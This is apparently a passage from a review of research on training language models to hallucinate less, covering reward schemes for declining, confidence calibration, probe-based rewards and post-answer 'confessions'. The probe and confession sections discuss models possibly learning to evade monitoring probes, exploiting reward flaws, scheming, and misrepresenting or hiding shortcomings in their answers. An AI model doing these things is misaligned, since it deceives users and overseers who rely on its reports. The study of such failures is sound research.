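| Natural Questions | 43.9% | 43.8% | 49.2% | 30.9% |
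| HotpotQA | 34.0% | 33.2% | 53.9% | 18.9% |
| MuSiQue | 10.5% | 8.2% | 64.7% | 16.0% |

Llama lost few correct answers, but Qwen lost nearly a fifth of them, with its average falling from 22.7% to 18.6%. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. On the same tests, the researchers' version of R-Tuning cut Qwen's wrong answers slightly further, to 11.3%, but left only 9.8% correct.

They also trained copies with a reward of −1 for both declining and errors. Llama stopped declining altogether. Averaged over the four sets, its correct answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7% and its wrong ones from 53.1% to 63.3%. This is direct evidence that training with right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing. Kang and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with rewards of +2 for correct answers and −3 for errors. Their models guessed on unfamiliar questions if declining also scored −3, and declined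 if it scored 0.

The reward for declining to answer, *a*, sets how cautious the model should be. If *p* is the probability that its answer is correct, answering has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, so the model should answer only when *p* is greater than (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* with Llama on CRAG, giving the model retrieved documents.

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
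|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% confidence | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% confidence | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right ones by only 1.1 points. Moving from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points and right ones by 6.1 points. Only about 13% of the additional answers withheld in the first step would have been right. A model that judged its odds perfectly would have withheld answers with a 25% to 50% chance of being right, so the model trained with −0.5 was apparently still too willing to answer. In the second step, about 63% would have been right, which fits a model that withholds answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. These percentages are rough because they come from differences between separate training runs.

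### Why a good reward can still leave invented answers

A reward sets how confident the model should be before it answers, but the model still has to estimate its confidence. Suppose it receives 100 questions about people's birthplaces. It has stored the answers to 40 and gets 38 of those right. It can only guess the other 60, and gets one in ten right.

If the model can tell the two groups apart, it answers the 40 and declines the 60. Now suppose it recognizes the names of 30 of the 60 people and can't distinguish questions about them from the 40 it can answer. It declines the 30 questions about unfamiliar names and has to treat the other 70 alike. It would get 41 of those 70 right (38 + 3), or about 59%. That is above 50%, so the best policy is to answer all 70.

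| Model and reward for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Declined | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good self-knowledge, −1 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 36 |
| Poor self-knowledge, −1 | 41 | 29 | 30 | 12 |
| Poor self-knowledge, −3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Even after perfect training, the second model still gives 27 wrong guesses, because it already gets the most reward possible given how well it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem. With −3 for errors, answering increases expected reward only when the chance of being correct is above 75%, so the second model should decline every question and withhold 41 correct answers. The first model should keep answering its 40 questions under either penalty.

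Associated hallucinations are a real example of this problem. In a test by Cheang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B gave 52 correct answers and 14 associated hallucinations per 100 questions about the most popular people. If a model declined all the other questions but couldn't tell these two groups apart, 79% of its remaining answers would be right. Even with a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score higher on average by answering than by declining, so it would keep all 14 errors.

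TruthRL may improve self-knowledge as well as caution. Wei and colleagues selected a set of difficult CRAG questions that almost none of the tested methods could answer. The trained Llama declined 84.5% of them and got 15.5% wrong, while some other versions got nearly all of them wrong. But a model could decline many of these questions just by recognizing that they are hard. A better test would mix questions the model can answer with questions it can't, all about equally well-known subjects.

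### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of declining, a model can answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about a question, answer it, and give a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is:

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is highest when *q* is *p*, where it equals *p*².

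If "Portland" has a 10% chance of being right and the model states a confidence of 90%, its expected reward is 0.1 − (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81), or −0.63. If it states 10%, the expected reward is 0.01. The training thus discourages the model from presenting a guess as knowledge, but not from guessing. Even a guess with poor odds has an expected reward slightly above zero if the stated confidence is accurate, so someone still has to decide which answers to ignore.

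Damani and colleagues trained the model on HotpotQA questions that each came with eight paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer were missing. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. They also tested the model on six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

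| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error with little effect on accuracy. On the other datasets, the error was about half that of the original model, but stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

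Good calibration isn't enough to identify guesses. A model that stated 62% confidence for every HotpotQA answer would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence couldn't be used to tell which answers were right. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other sets. That is better than chance, and this separation carried over to new subjects better than calibration did, but the model would still give many invented answers with high confidence.

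The instruction to discuss uncertainty had a smaller effect than the reward. When the researchers gave that instruction to the model trained only for correctness, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the discussion. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer.

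### Rewards from internal probes

Short answers are easy to grade, but a long biography may contain dozens of claims, and checking each one with a web search is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as a cheaper grader for Gemma-3-12B. The system works as follows:

1. One probe finds specific claims in the model's text, and a second estimates whether each claim is invented.
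2. For each suspicious claim, the system asks the model to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. A third probe scores withdrawals and a fourth scores corrections. Training rewards the model according to these scores, and also for staying clear and on topic.

The researchers trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had graded everything.

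The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less on its own. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which led it to hallucinate less in the text that followed. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the improvement therefore disappears when the trained model runs without the monitor.

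The trained model made fewer errors while saying about as much as before. Its responses contained an average of 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 before training, although inserting corrections lowered this to 59.1. Accuracy on ten standard tests stayed about the same, though it fell 2 points on one. The monitor missed 44% of the trained model's invented claims, and the model validly corrected or withdrew only 58% of the rest, or about a third of the total.

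A model trained against a probe might learn to satisfy the probe instead of becoming more accurate. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose internal activity the training could not change. They found no sign that the trained model had learned to evade the probes, but they caution that longer training might change this. They also graded the final answers with the same model they had used to label the training data, and with similar prompts, so some errors in the labels could have gone unnoticed despite their manual checks.

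A reward can also be wrong from the start. Kang and colleagues trained models to judge whether answers were correct, using data in which every unfamiliar answer was true. The models then tended to approve unfamiliar answers, including false ones. *PAIR* (2026) describes a similar failure in multi-step agents. After an early mistake, the probe gave higher scores to later steps that agreed with the mistake, so the reward discouraged the agent from correcting it. A probe that mainly detects recall could likewise reward a model for answering that Obama was born in Chicago.

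### Confessing after the answer

In December 2025, OpenAI described a method that trains a model to report on its answers separately, without changing the reward for the answers themselves. After answering, the model is asked for a "confession", an account of whether it followed its instructions and policies. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the answer, so the model has less incentive to hide it.

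OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on hallucination, failures to follow instructions, scheming and attempts to exploit flaws in a reward. When the model's answer misrepresented something or left out a shortcoming, the model often admitted this in its confession. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

Confession should work best when the model has some internal sign of the problem. If it claims to have run code it never ran, the conversation may contain evidence against the claim. An invented birthplace for Brenda Johnston might also be easy to confess, because guesses about unfamiliar people differ clearly from recalled facts in a model's hidden states. It is harder for the model to confess that "Chicago" is a wrong answer for Obama's birthplace. If it processes that answer in almost the same way as a correct memory, it can sincerely but wrongly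 report that it recalled a fact. A reward for honesty gives the model no new information about Obama.

Admissions of guessing are also difficult to grade. A grader can check whether "Portland" is false more easily than whether the model guessed it. If the grader rewards admissions only when the answer is wrong, a model that admits to a lucky guess loses reward. The model would then learn to predict its errors, much as in calibration training, rather than to report where its answers came from.

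### Does the training carry over to new subjects?

The strongest evidence that honesty training carries over to new kinds of questions comes from TruthRL, because three of its four test sets played no part in training. The model also improved slightly on the math problems in GSM8K, with accuracy rising from 83.0% to 84.6% and wrong answers falling from 16.3% to 12.7%. It declined only 2.7% of those problems, so it hadn't learned to refuse every question that looked different from its training questions.

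The effect still varied between tests. Of the questions it didn't get right, the trained Llama gave wrong answers to about 27% on CRAG and 55% on Natural Questions, down from 88% on Natural Questions before training. Apart from GSM8K, all these tests consist of short factual questions with one accepted answer, so they provide little evidence about invented details in long documents.

R-Tuning's results are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that a model can apply to new tasks, and the high refusal rates on unanswerable questions support this. But when they measured how well the models ranked correct answers above wrong ones on subjects left out of training, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in only four of six comparisons. With LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, for example, it scored 74.6 out of 100, against 78.1 for ordinary fine-tuning.

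Training can also fail to carry over between kinds of error on the same subject. For example, Cheang and colleagues' refusal training worked for unfamiliar people but not for associated hallucinations. A developer who tested only obscure names could easily miss this failure.

Reinforcement learning has another side effect that these studies didn't measure. Atmakuru and Goyal found that rewarding a correct final answer can strengthen false statements in the reasoning that led to it. The methods of Wei and colleagues and Damani and colleagues also reward the whole attempt according to its final answer and stated confidence, so they could make a model answer more carefully but also memorize some of the false claims in its reasoning.

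Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta took some of this research into account when it trained Llama 3, by keeping the fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had already learned. But newer models don't always decline to answer more often than their predecessors, as Anthropic found with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.
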